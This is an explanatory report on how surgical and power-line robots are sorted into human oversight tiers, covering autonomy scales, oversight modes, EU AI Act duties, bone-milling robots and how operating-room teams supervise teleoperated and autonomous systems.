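# Human oversight tiers for robots in surgery and critical infrastructure: continuous supervision and redundancy

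## Robots in surgery and critical infrastructure, and what human oversight means

Surgeons and utility companies use robots for work in which a mistake can kill. In the operating room, a robot may hold the instruments inside a patient or mill bone to fit an implant. Outdoors, robots patrol power lines and handle live electrical equipment. Human oversight means that people watch these robots and step in when something goes wrong, and tiered oversight makes the supervision stricter when the potential harm is greater. A robot that photographs a cable needs less watching than one that cuts next to an artery. The strictest tier combines continuous supervision with redundancy. Under continuous supervision, a qualified person watches the robot throughout its operation and has the means, authority and time to intervene. Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a safety function.

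Critical infrastructure is a public policy term. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows European Union usage and defines it as the physical or virtual assets and systems that maintain vital functions of society. A 2022 EU directive lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport, drinking water and health.

### Four kinds of robot

Most surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves them. The surgeon sits at a console, sees inside the patient through a three-dimensional camera, and steers instruments that enter the body through small incisions. Three or four mechanical arms at the bedside hold the instruments. This is teleoperation, in which a person directs a robot's movements in real time, from nearby or far away. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device "is not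 actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". The best-known example is the da Vinci. Its maker, Intuitive (2026), reported 11,710 installed systems at the end of June 2026.

Orthopaedic surgeons also use machines that execute a plan the surgeon has approved. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* describes how this works in total knee arthroplasty (the replacement of a knee joint). The surgeon chooses the implant's size and position on a CT scan, exposes the knee, fixes one tracker to the thigh bone and one to the shin bone, and registers landmarks on the bone so that the system can match the leg to the scan. After checking the match, the surgeon clamps the leg to the robot, which removes bone with a motorised burr. The surgeon supervises the milling to protect the surrounding soft tissue. ROBODOC, a system of this type,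 entered patient care in 1992. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* explains that it works without manual input and that the surgeon must press an emergency stop if something unexpected happens.

Autonomy in surgery is not new and does not require machine learning. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, point out that bone milling is "programmed rather than learned", yet they place it at level 4 on a six-level scale of surgical autonomy and teleoperation at level 1.

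Inspection robots and drones examine equipment without altering it. In Kunming, in southwest China, a snake-shaped robot crawls along 10-kilovolt lines, gets past obstacles by itself and searches for hazards with infrared, thermal and laser sensors, according to Xinhua's *Meet snake-shaped robot patrolling China's power lines* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026) adds that it can operate round the clock. The United States has 6.3 million miles of distribution lines, and manual surveys for overgrown trees cost so much that utilities check each line only once every few years, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes. The main danger with an inspection robot is that it will miss a defect, but a missed defect may take weeks to cause a failure, which leaves people some time to check the findings.

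Robots that act on live equipment are less common. Heilongjiang Electric Power, in northeast China, uses a two-armed robot that connects new lines to 10-kilovolt wires, trims branches and replaces surge arresters while the current stays on. Electricians who once worked at height in a strong electric field now control it from the ground with a tablet, according to a Russian trade-press report, *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026). Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) describes a similar deployment.

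These kinds can overlap within one machine. State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company's *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (2026), a press release about fitting bird repellents to live lines, describes a robot whose operators control the whole process remotely while its arms grab, position and install the parts autonomously. A single label for that robot would mislead, so it makes more sense to assign tiers function by function. An oversight tier is then a class of robot functions that must all meet the same minimum of human supervision and technical protection.

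Direct human control does not guarantee a safe result. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an operator in a virtual-reality headset steers a robot arm towards one switch with a similar switch beside it. In a simulated pushbutton task, plain teleoperation ended safely in five of nine runs. All nine ended safely with a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler system that checks each command and blocks or replaces those that break set limits. On a physical robot in the laboratory, the monitor kept the tool at least 5 centimetres from the neighbouring device. Operators reported ten successful operations in twelve rounds, and the robot never actuated the wrong switch. The samples are small. If the rounds were independent, zero wrong-switch errors in twelve would still be compatible with a true error rate of about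 one in five.

### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is a demanding standard, because a hospital that trains a supervisor and seats her in front of a screen still lacks effective oversight if her supervision makes injuries no less likely or severe.

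The framework distinguishes at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people watch the task as it happens and halt, modify or override individual outputs before the outputs do damage. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns across many uses, then recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties.

In the knee operation, the surgeon who watches the burr works in the real-time layer. An engineer who compares several hundred operations and finds that the burr tends to cut too deep works in the systemic layer, and a hospital officer who withdraws the robot until the manufacturer has met its obligations works in the compliance layer. Continuous supervision belongs to the real-time layer. The engineer and the officer may protect later patients, but they cannot help the one being operated on.

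Gaube and colleagues also list the conditions for either activity to succeed. For monitoring, the relevant information has to reach the supervisor, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the supervisor needs the ability to act, including authority, skill and willingness, and the action has to be feasible at that moment. An electrician with a tablet may fail on any of these points. The camera may not show the far side of the clamp, the picture may arrive late, or the electrician may see the fault but have no command that corrects it. People are also poor at watching passively for long periods.

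All of these conditions apply within a time budget, which is the interval between the first detectable sign of a fault and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. The supervisor has to notice the fault, understand it and act within that interval.

The framework is conceptual. Its creators tested whether their documentation template was usable for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether it reduced harm. Applying the framework to a milling robot with a fixed program is an extension, though a natural one, because a supervisor has to see the fault and be able to stop the machine whether or not its software uses machine learning.

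The common terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a robot's decisions. A person is in the loop when the robot cannot take a given action until that person approves it. Electric utilities already organise manual switching in much this way. In the procedures that Liu and colleagues cite, a system operator issues the order, and the worker at the panel checks the nameplate and the sequence before operating the device. A person is on the loop when the robot acts by itself and continues unless the person watching it intervenes, as the surgeon can during bone milling.

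Interrupting a robot helps only if the robot can enter a safe state, meaning a condition it can hold after a fault without causing further harm. In the switching experiment, the arm returned to its initial pose and waited for new authorisation when the tool had reached its limit and the operator's command still pushed towards the wrong device. Whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions. This design relies on somebody being there to notice an error, which may no longer be the case once the car makes deliveries with nobody inside.

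Redundancy provides a second protection in case the first fails. According to *New Technologies in Knee Arthroplasty*, autonomous knee robots have built-in safeguards against removing bone beyond the plan, and the surgeon also has an emergency switch. If the software safeguard fails, the surgeon can still stop the burr. But the two protections need to fail for different reasons. If the scan is matched incorrectly to the leg, the burr and the safeguard may both follow the wrong boundary, leaving the surgeon's own view of the knee as the only check.

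### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood think the word "oversight" covers too much. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as a programmed limit on a machine's actions or a requirement that a person approve each step. They use "oversight" for work that happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance. This work detects failures, repairs the damage and gives organisations a reason to prevent the next one. They call the two together "supervision". By these definitions, much of the real-time layer, including continuous supervision, is control.

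The boundary is blurred even in their own account. They describe an "active oversight" in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when needed. They also grant that managers can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector either as one system with a person in the loop or as an automated line with separate oversight. Gaube and colleagues' broader meaning is closer to the language of regulation, including the EU's AI Act. It is also more convenient for robots, because the person who watches the machine is often the one who stops it.

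Still, the narrower vocabulary makes it clear that oversight meant to prevent harm requires a means of control, which the broad vocabulary can obscure. A supervisor who sees the burr heading for a ligament cannot prevent the injury without a working stop button. Approval can also fail to provide control. Manheim and Homewood warn that having a person confirm a computed decision may be only a formality, and they want anyone who relies on a human in the loop to show, for each specific risk, why that person's presence is sufficient.

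### One patient or many people

In surgery, a catastrophic outcome is the death or permanent injury of one patient. The FDA has received reports of both in connection with robotically assisted surgery, but most reports concern malfunctions such as broken components or image problems, generally without injury. The reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm because they may be duplicated or inaccurate, and a report alone often does not establish whether the device caused the event.

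In critical infrastructure, a catastrophe is harm that spreads through connected systems to many people. Sharma and Pursiainen draw on the theory of "normal accidents", in which small disturbances in tightly coupled systems can grow into an outage of the whole system. Disturbances often escalate in electricity and communications because so much else depends on them. They also claim that AI systems cope with the kinds of variation found in their training data but struggle with cascades that no one modelled. They support this claim with argument and earlier literature, and report no tests of their own.

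A design flaw in a surgical robot can also injure many people, but it does so one operation at a time, so a manufacturer or regulator has a chance to withdraw the machine after the first injuries. A cascading infrastructure failure may not leave time to intervene before many people are harmed.

When something goes wrong during surgery, the surgeon can often stop the robot, look, and correct the plan or finish the operation by hand. Stopping can harm the patient, who may be bleeding at the time, but a trained person is standing beside a single patient and can take over.

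In infrastructure, stopping the robot is separate from stopping the service. A live-line robot can halt while the line is still live, perhaps with a connection half made. Cutting the current would protect whoever has to go up and finish the job, but it would also cut off everyone who depends on that line. US workplace rules, as Liu and colleagues summarise them, generally require employers to de-energise exposed live parts before work begins, unless this is infeasible or introduces additional hazards. A nuclear reactor is the extreme case, because its fuel gives off heat after shutdown and the cooling has to keep running. Some faults also develop faster than anyone can react, and Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation inside preset limits for balancing grid loads within milliseconds.

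Tiered oversight has to cover both settings, and its users draw on several sets of rules and proposals. Medical-device regulation governs surgical robots, and workplace-safety rules govern work near live conductors. The AI Act adds requirements for certain high-risk systems. Technical standards on functional safety and controllability are more detailed but largely voluntary. The scales that rank robots or match them to forms of supervision come mostly from researchers. Sharma and Pursiainen, for example, based their four modes of oversight on recent literature and aligned them with work by the International Organization for Standardization. A hospital or grid operator may therefore have a binding duty to provide oversight but only a proposal for deciding how much a given robot needs.

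## How a robot is assigned to an oversight tier

Hospitals, utilities and regulators can classify robots with three kinds of scheme. An autonomy scale ranks a robot by how much of a task it plans, decides and carries out itself. A set of oversight modes describes what the person does, from approving each action to setting limits in advance. A legal risk class depends mainly on what a product is for, and it brings legal duties. An oversight tier has to set a minimum for both human supervision and technical protection, and none of these schemes fully specifies both.

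### Levels of autonomy

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the six levels of autonomy that surgical researchers mostly use. They took the idea from the existing levels of automation for road vehicles and offered their version as one possible framework for discussion. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted the scale to surgery with advice from surgeons. The two versions are similar but differ in important ways.

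| Level | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot follows the user's commands. Teleoperated robots belong here. | The surgeon uses no robotic equipment. |
| 1 | The robot gives mechanical guidance while a person keeps continuous control. | The surgeon directly controls every movement. Teleoperated robots belong here. |
| 2 | The robot performs a specific task after a person starts it. | The robot executes preprogrammed actions, and the surgeon supplies the information that defines them. |
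| 3 | The robot generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one. | The robot proposes strategies for the individual patient, then executes the one the surgeon has approved. |
| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. | The robot selects the best plan itself, executes it once the surgeon approves, and can finish without help. |
| 5 | The robot performs an entire operation with no human. | The robot plans and operates without prior approval and copes with every adverse condition. |

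Both versions assign a robot a number based on how work is divided between the robot and the surgeon. A da Vinci is a 0 in one version and a 1 in the other.

A hospital cannot tell from a robot's level number how closely to supervise it. Yang and colleagues describe a surgeon who watches a level 2 robot sew and intervenes as needed. Their level 3 robot "can perform a task without close oversight". At level 4 a doctor supervises again, much as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee. A hospital that based its staffing on these levels would relax supervision at level 3 and tighten it at level 4.

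Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 FDA records and identified 49 surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They put 42 (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3, and none at level 4 or 5. The level 3 robots are the TSolution One (formerly ROBODOC), which mills bone; one that proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide; and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. The level 2 robots include AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete.

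These figures count robot models, so they do not show what share of operations takes place at each level. One researcher screened the records and identified the devices, and the review reports no check on whether a second reader would assign the same levels. The review also gives each robot the highest level that any of its functions reaches. That is reasonable in a survey of technology but less useful for deciding how much supervision a robot needs, because it may spend most of an operation holding still and only a few minutes cutting by itself.

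Even so, the count is better evidence than the general statements it contradicts. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A human in the loop in surgery automation* that most surgical robots were already at level 3, but they gave no count or list of devices. Lee and colleagues list every level 2 and level 3 system with its main features, so readers can dispute the placement of a particular device.

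Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that human oversight does not decrease as surgical robots become more autonomous, because the surgeon does less of the operation by hand and spends more of it supervising. They were answering Yang and colleagues, who had warned that harmful malfunctions would become more likely as oversight decreased and robots took over more of the sensing, deciding and acting. On the view that supervision increases, a high autonomy level is a reason to require more of the supervisor, but the level does not determine what those requirements should be.

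### Four functions in place of one number

In its 2017 technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC TR 60601-4-1), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on current state and sensing. The report splits a task into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring what happens. A robot may have a high degree of autonomy in one function and none in another.

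In *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, Wang, Bai and Ren (2026) use the four functions to describe an assistant robot that they propose but have not tested on patients. When the surgeon gives a general instruction, such as to pull back a flap of tissue, the robot generates the detailed movements for each instrument. It monitors the tissue, the tools and its own uncertainty. It executes small movements within safety limits, and the surgeon can override it at any time. The surgeon selects the task, and the robot may select only among small movements inside limits that people have approved beforehand.

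Wang and colleagues place this robot at level 2 to 3. The four-part description is more useful to a supervisor than the number, because it identifies which decisions she still makes and which movements she has to watch. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) treats the six-level scale as a simplification of the IEC's scheme. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review, warns that a single autonomy label can hide important differences. It recommends stating separately what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who approves high-risk actions and remains accountable.

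The IEC report does not assign a robot to an oversight tier. It offers three methods for estimating the degree of autonomy, but *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) points out that it gives no way to convert a result from one method to another and does not derive a level of risk from the degree of autonomy. The report is also purely informative, and the IEC states that nobody should use it as the basis for a test procedure. The working group that Chinzei led on the first international safety standard for surgical robots left requirements for autonomous functions out of the draft because it wanted more experience before making any mandatory.

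### Oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen start from the person's role. They distinguish four modes and suggest where each belongs in critical infrastructure:

- Full automation suits routine operation and physical stabilisation that is too fast for people, provided that the system's design and safeguards ensure safety.
- On-the-loop supervision suits predictive maintenance and steady operation, where a person must be able to take over if the system misreads an anomaly.
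- In-the-loop approval suits high-consequence decisions, such as how to restore or reconfigure a service after a failure.
- Human-in-command suits crises. People set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the system works only within them.

The choice of mode depends on task complexity, risk, the consequences of an error, legal and ethical requirements, the required response time, operator workload, and the respective strengths of people and machines. Sharma and Pursiainen attach no weights or thresholds to these factors, so two careful engineers could choose different modes for the same robot. Sharma and Pursiainen regard the modes as ideal types and expect a real system to switch between them or run several at once.

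They also recommend oversight modes by sector. For robots that inspect power lines, pipelines and wind farms, they suggest on-the-loop supervision or in-the-loop approval, with humans in command during a large outage. For water systems and digital infrastructure, they recommend on-the-loop supervision of routine inspection and human approval of any intervention that affects safety or continuity of service. Their recommendations for transport are similar, with more human authority in emergencies. For health care, they recommend human approval by default.

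This default is too broad to determine how a hospital should supervise a surgical robot. It covers delivery carts, patient monitoring and perimeter security as well as robot-assisted surgery. It also doesn't specify what the person has to approve. In teleoperated surgery, the surgeon commands every movement, so separate approval would add nothing. With a milling robot, the surgeon could approve the whole plan once or approve each bone surface. Both arrangements put a person in the loop, but approving each surface gives the surgeon a chance to notice a registration error before the robot starts on the next surface.

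Operators of uncrewed boats have an older scheme that defines its categories directly by the amount of supervision. ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* defines attended operation as continuous supervision by vigilant people who are ready to act. In monitored operation, an operator checks the vessel at regular intervals, does other work in between and relies partly on alarms. In independent operation, the operator reviews the vessel's status only periodically, and the vessel may be too far away for anyone to intervene physically in time.

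ACT classifies autonomy and supervision separately. Remote piloting is always attended, but a vessel at any other level of autonomy may be attended or unattended. The operator considers the environment and the vessel's abilities, then chooses enough supervision to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. In one of ACT's scenarios, a 20-foot survey boat is ten nautical miles from shore in light traffic and clear weather. The boat can follow a list of mission objectives by itself but cannot raise an alarm. The lack of an alarm is a strong reason to watch the boat more closely, and a scale based only on the boat's ability to carry out a mission would leave it out.

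The scheme also requires a constant data link for an operation to count as attended, however many people sit at the console. The same condition would be sensible for a robot on a power line, since a supervisor cannot continuously watch a machine whose signal comes and goes. ACT provides terms for making decisions about oversight, but leaves each organisation to define the risk it will tolerate and make those decisions itself.

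### Legal risk class in the European Union

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use. It permits high-risk systems only under strict conditions, and a robot can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The product route, in Article 6(1), covers an AI system that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must fall under a law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. This route usually covers AI in surgical robots, through the EU's medical-device law.

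The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which Sharma and Pursiainen summarise as including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's recitals describe these components as directly protecting the infrastructure or people without being necessary for the infrastructure to function, and give water-pressure monitoring as an example. A robot that photographs insulators or clamps a new wire to a power line does not obviously fit this description, but software that detects a dangerous condition on the line and cuts the power fits it better.

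Article 14, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The maker can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

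Article 26 applies to that organisation, which could be a hospital or a grid operator. The organisation must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the system may present a risk, the organisation must suspend use and notify the maker and the authorities.

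High-risk robots therefore all fall into one broad legal tier, but Article 14 requires the oversight of each to be in proportion to its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Neither article sets a maximum reaction time, a number of robots per supervisor or a failure rate for the stop function.

The Act adds a stricter check for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The Act does not require this check for robots, but a hospital could use it to approve a surgical plan, when there is time for a second surgeon to look at the scan. It would be useless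 for stopping a burr, because waiting for two people to agree could itself cause the injury.

No hospital or utility has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The Annex III duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure safety components, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, including medical devices. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had supported these dates in March.

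The Omnibus also treated machinery and medical devices differently. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that, under the provisional deal of May 2026, the AI Act would no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission would gain the power to add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation, which the final Omnibus amends. Medical devices received only a more limited mechanism for reducing overlap between the AI Act and medical device rules. In March, Parliament had supported moving more product laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply. Under the May deal, makers of surgical robots that contain AI should still prepare for Article 14.

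An industrial robot for power lines is harder to assign to a tier. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, contains the clause for Section B products, to which Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. But the clause covers systems that are high-risk through the product route. If machinery now falls under it, a robot function that also counts as a safety component of the electricity supply would, on a plain reading, still be subject to the Act through Annex III. The utility would then have to check each function separately to know which oversight rules applied.

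The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) sees the Omnibus as a clear shift of industrial AI towards product-safety law. It advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards until harmonised standards appear.

### A bone-milling robot under each scheme

The knee operation described earlier is a good test case because researchers have placed the same kind of robot at different levels. In that operation, the surgeon chooses the implant's size and position, and the robot mills the bone under her supervision.

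Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3 because its software plans a procedure for the individual patient and the robot carries it out under supervision. Gumbs and colleagues put robots of this type at level 4 because the machine carries out the step that changes the tissue. They apply the same reasoning to robotic radiosurgery in the brain and to laser eye surgery, where the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye before the laser makes the cuts.

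Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, describe robots that drill the jaw for a dental implant according to a plan while a clinician supervises continuously. Some of these robots also move to the drilling site by themselves once the clinician has defined the path in and out. Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues place them at level 2 on Yang's scale.

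Disagreement over whether ROBODOC belongs at level 2 or level 3 is mainly about what counts as the plan. If the plan is the implant's size and position, which the surgeon chooses, the robot is carrying out a defined task and is at level 2. Chinzei writes that the system generates the cutting path from three-dimensional images, and the operator approves it and then monitors the cutting. ROBODOC therefore fits level 3 if the cutting path is the plan, but only loosely, because Lee and colleagues also expect a level 3 robot to update its strategy from live data.

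Level 4 fits the published definitions less well. Yang and colleagues reserve it for robots that make medical decisions, and Lee and colleagues for robots that select the best plan themselves and can complete the operation without help. A milling robot meets neither requirement. Gumbs and colleagues are still right that the machine does the cutting. The robot fully controls execution but has very little role in selecting the plan, and a single number cannot represent both.

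| Scheme | Result for bone milling | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level, Lee and colleagues | Level 3 | Software designs a plan for the patient, and the surgeon approves it. |
| Autonomy level, Gumbs and colleagues | Level 4 | The machine removes the tissue. |
| Autonomy level, Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues, for a similar dental task | Level 2 | The robot performs a predefined task under continuous supervision. |
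| Four functions, IEC | Surgeon and software generate, surgeon selects, robot executes, both monitor | Each function can have its own degree of autonomy. |
| Oversight mode, Sharma and Pursiainen | In the loop for the plan, on the loop during milling | The robot needs approval to start and then continues until somebody stops it. |
| Supervision class, ACT | Attended | The surgeon watches throughout and is ready to act. |
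| AI Act | High-risk only if the robot contains AI in the legal sense | A fixed program written by people probably falls outside the Act. |

The levels for the TSolution One, active bone-milling robots and dental robots come from the researchers named in the table. The other results follow from applying each definition to the knee operation.

The surgeon does the same work whether the robot is classed as autonomy level 2, 3 or 4. She approves the plan, watches the burr and keeps a hand near the stop. A hospital that based its supervision rules on the level would supervise the same operation differently depending on which paper's classification it used.

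The legal result has a similar weakness. The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. If a manufacturer used machine learning to outline the bones on the scan, the planning software could become a high-risk AI system. An older robot with a fixed program would probably stay outside the Act, even though its burr could cut the same ligament. Medical-device law would still cover both machines. In the United States, the FDA treats every robot in the review by Lee and colleagues as a moderate-risk device, so the FDA's classification does not separate a milling robot from a camera holder either.

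### Severity, reversibility and time to harm

Autonomy is a poor measure of risk because it leaves out what the robot can damage. The hair-transplant robot is at level 3 in the FDA review, and the da Vinci is at level 1. Sorting by autonomy would therefore put the hair robot in the stricter tier, even though its errors may ruin some grafts while an error with the da Vinci beside a major artery may kill the patient. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific". Yang and colleagues note that level 3 can have very different regulatory implications for a home-assistance robot and a surgical robot.

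More autonomy can also make a device safer. IEC's reasons for adding it include faster reactions, more consistent procedures and a lower overall risk. The pacemaker is an extreme case, since it would be useless if a doctor had to approve each pulse. Gumbs and colleagues place it at level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts on the heart for years with no clinician in the loop.

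Autonomy changes how an accident can happen. Chinzei summarizes that it introduces no new hazard but can introduce new sources of hazardous situations. A burr can injure a ligament whether a surgeon or a program guides it, but when a program guides it, the surgeon may lose track of what it will do next and react too late. IEC draws the same lesson from aviation, where airlines often added automation to control risk and the automation later contributed to fatal accidents. The assessment should therefore include the autonomy scale as a guide to how supervision might fail. Three other properties of the function determine how much protection it needs.

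Severity is the worst harm the function could plausibly cause, including the number of people affected. It determines how reliable the protection as a whole has to be, which engineers can express as a safety integrity level. Severity depends on the setting as well as the machine. A live-line robot that disables a feeder to a row of street lamps causes an inconvenience, while the same mistake on the only line to a hospital could endanger patients. Chinzei notes that an event that would be harmless outside a patient's body can be fatal inside it.

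Reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo an effect before the harm becomes permanent, helps decide when the human check should come. An operator can retake a blurred photograph of an insulator, so checking the pictures afterwards is enough. A surgeon cannot restore milled bone and may be able to compensate with a different implant, but the surgeon's main decision has to come before the cut. A robot that connects a wire to a live line falls somewhere between the two, because a crew can often disconnect a wrong wire but cannot undo an electric shock to a person.

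Time to harm determines whether a person can serve as protection. If the supervisor would have too little time to intervene, technical protection has to prevent the accident. She can have too little time even if the fault began much earlier, because a registration error may exist for several minutes before the burr visibly leaves its proper path.

The severity of a possible error and the speed of response required can call for opposite levels of human involvement. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval when an error would do major harm, but they also recommend full automation for preventing cascading electrical failures, where the harm could be very large and people are too slow. Both recommendations can be followed if engineers and operators approve the limits in advance, the automatic system acts within them, and a separate protective function responds during the milliseconds when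 nobody can intervene.

By the same reasoning, bone milling belongs in the top tier. The possible harm is serious and partly irreversible, so the surgeon should approve the plan and check the registration before the robot starts. The burr can do damage within seconds, so a surgeon has to watch it throughout with a stop within reach, and a software boundary has to guard against errors that happen too fast for the surgeon to stop. An inspection drone that only takes pictures can be in a much lower tier, even if it flies its whole route autonomously, provided it cannot fall on anyone or touch a live conductor.

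None of the schemes gives numbers for these judgements. Sharma and Pursiainen give no cut-off between their modes, ACT lets the operator decide what risk is tolerable, and Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate without defining the term. Two utilities with the same robot may therefore put it in different tiers. An inspector can judge which is right only if each has written down the worst harm it considered, whether a crew could undo that harm, and how many seconds it expected to have for a response.

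## Continuous supervision in the operating room

Several people supervise a surgical robot because no one in the operating room can see everything that matters. Each watches a different part of the operation and has different ways of intervening.

### Who watches what

Gallbladder removal is a good example because it is common and researchers often use it to test new robots. The patient is under general anaesthesia. The surgeon makes a few small incisions and puts a port (a hollow tube) through each, and the team attaches the robot's arms to the ports. The surgeon then sits down at the console, usually a few metres from the table.

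From the console, the surgeon supervises the tissue and the tips of the instruments. She decides which structure is the bile duct and which is the artery, whether the view is good enough to cut, and whether to stop using the robot and finish another way. The magnified picture fills most of her field of vision, so she cannot see a robot arm pressing on the patient's shoulder. She can also lose track of an instrument that has drifted out of the camera's view.

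The bedside assistant, often another surgeon or a trainee, stands beside the patient in sterile clothing and watches the robot's arms from outside the body. The assistant also changes instruments, cleans the camera and suctions blood. If the surgeon abandons the robot, the assistant removes the instruments and detaches the arms so that people can reach the patient.

The anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing, circulation and depth of anaesthesia. Muscle relaxation is especially important in a robotic operation, because a patient who coughs or moves can tear tissue against the rigid instruments. The gas that holds the abdomen open can slow the heart, and the anaesthetist normally notices this first and asks the surgeon to pause. A scrub nurse prepares the instruments and loads the clips. A second nurse works outside the sterile area, deals with cables and error messages, and keeps the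 equipment for an open operation ready.

The surgical team depends on talking to each other. The surgeon is looking into the viewer and cannot see her colleagues gesture, so they have to warn her aloud, or the assistant has to stop the robot himself.

The bedside team also takes over when the robot fails. During a pig operation in *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), the robot at the animal's side stopped reporting its state for 3.7 minutes, and the system needed a software restart. A surgeon at a console can do very little for a bleeding patient during such a failure, so someone at the table must be able to act without the robot.

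### Controls that depend on a person's presence

Teleoperated robots have controls that tie movement to the surgeon's presence. On a da Vinci, a sensor at the viewer detects the surgeon's head. When she lifts it away, the instruments hold their position and do not respond to the hand controls until she returns to the viewer and takes hold of the controls again. A clutch pedal briefly disconnects the hand controls so that she can move her hands to a comfortable position without moving the instruments. Another pedal switches the hand controls from the instruments to the camera, and others turn on the electric current that cuts or seals tissue.

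Surgeons disconnect and reconnect often. The analysis of the same pig experiment covered 46 re-engagements in about 28 minutes of robotic operating, roughly one every 37 seconds. Each time, the software has to match the positions of the hand and the instrument again, because a mismatch could make the instrument's tip jump.

A head sensor detects only whether someone's head is in the viewer. It cannot detect whether the surgeon is paying attention or determine whether holding the instruments still is the right response. A frozen grasper helps if it is pinching a bleeding vessel shut, but it may do damage if it is pulling on the liver while the patient breathes.

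Engineers can also require a person's presence when a machine moves by itself. A hold-to-run control lets the machine move only while the operator keeps pressing it. The general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, accepts this as a protection against crushing if the operator can see the moving part.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits. The robot's software, which had learned from recordings of a surgeon, could turn on the cutting current only if five conditions held at once. The software's request for current had to be strong enough, the request had to occur twice in a row, the jaw of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and a human operator's interlock had to permit the current. The first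 two conditions guard against a momentary software error, and the third guards against a badly placed instrument.

### When the robot moves by itself

In teleoperation, a distracted surgeon usually stops moving her hands, and the instruments stop too. A robot carrying out a plan continues whether or not she is paying attention. If something goes wrong, she has to notice, decide what to do and press a control in the time available.

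A surgeon supervising a robot also knows less about what will happen next than one who moves the instruments herself. When software chooses the movement, she has to infer the target from the instrument's path, and a correct approach may look the same as a wrong one until the last centimetre. In the knee operation, she can compare the burr's movement with the plan she approved beforehand. In the abdomen, the tissue stretches and slides as the robot handles it, so a plan made at the start is soon out of date.

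To take over from a robot, a surgeon has to stop it and then match her hand controls to the position where it left the instruments before she can steer them. A hospital that wants to know whether its surgeons can rescue an operation therefore has to time both the stop and the first useful movement afterwards.

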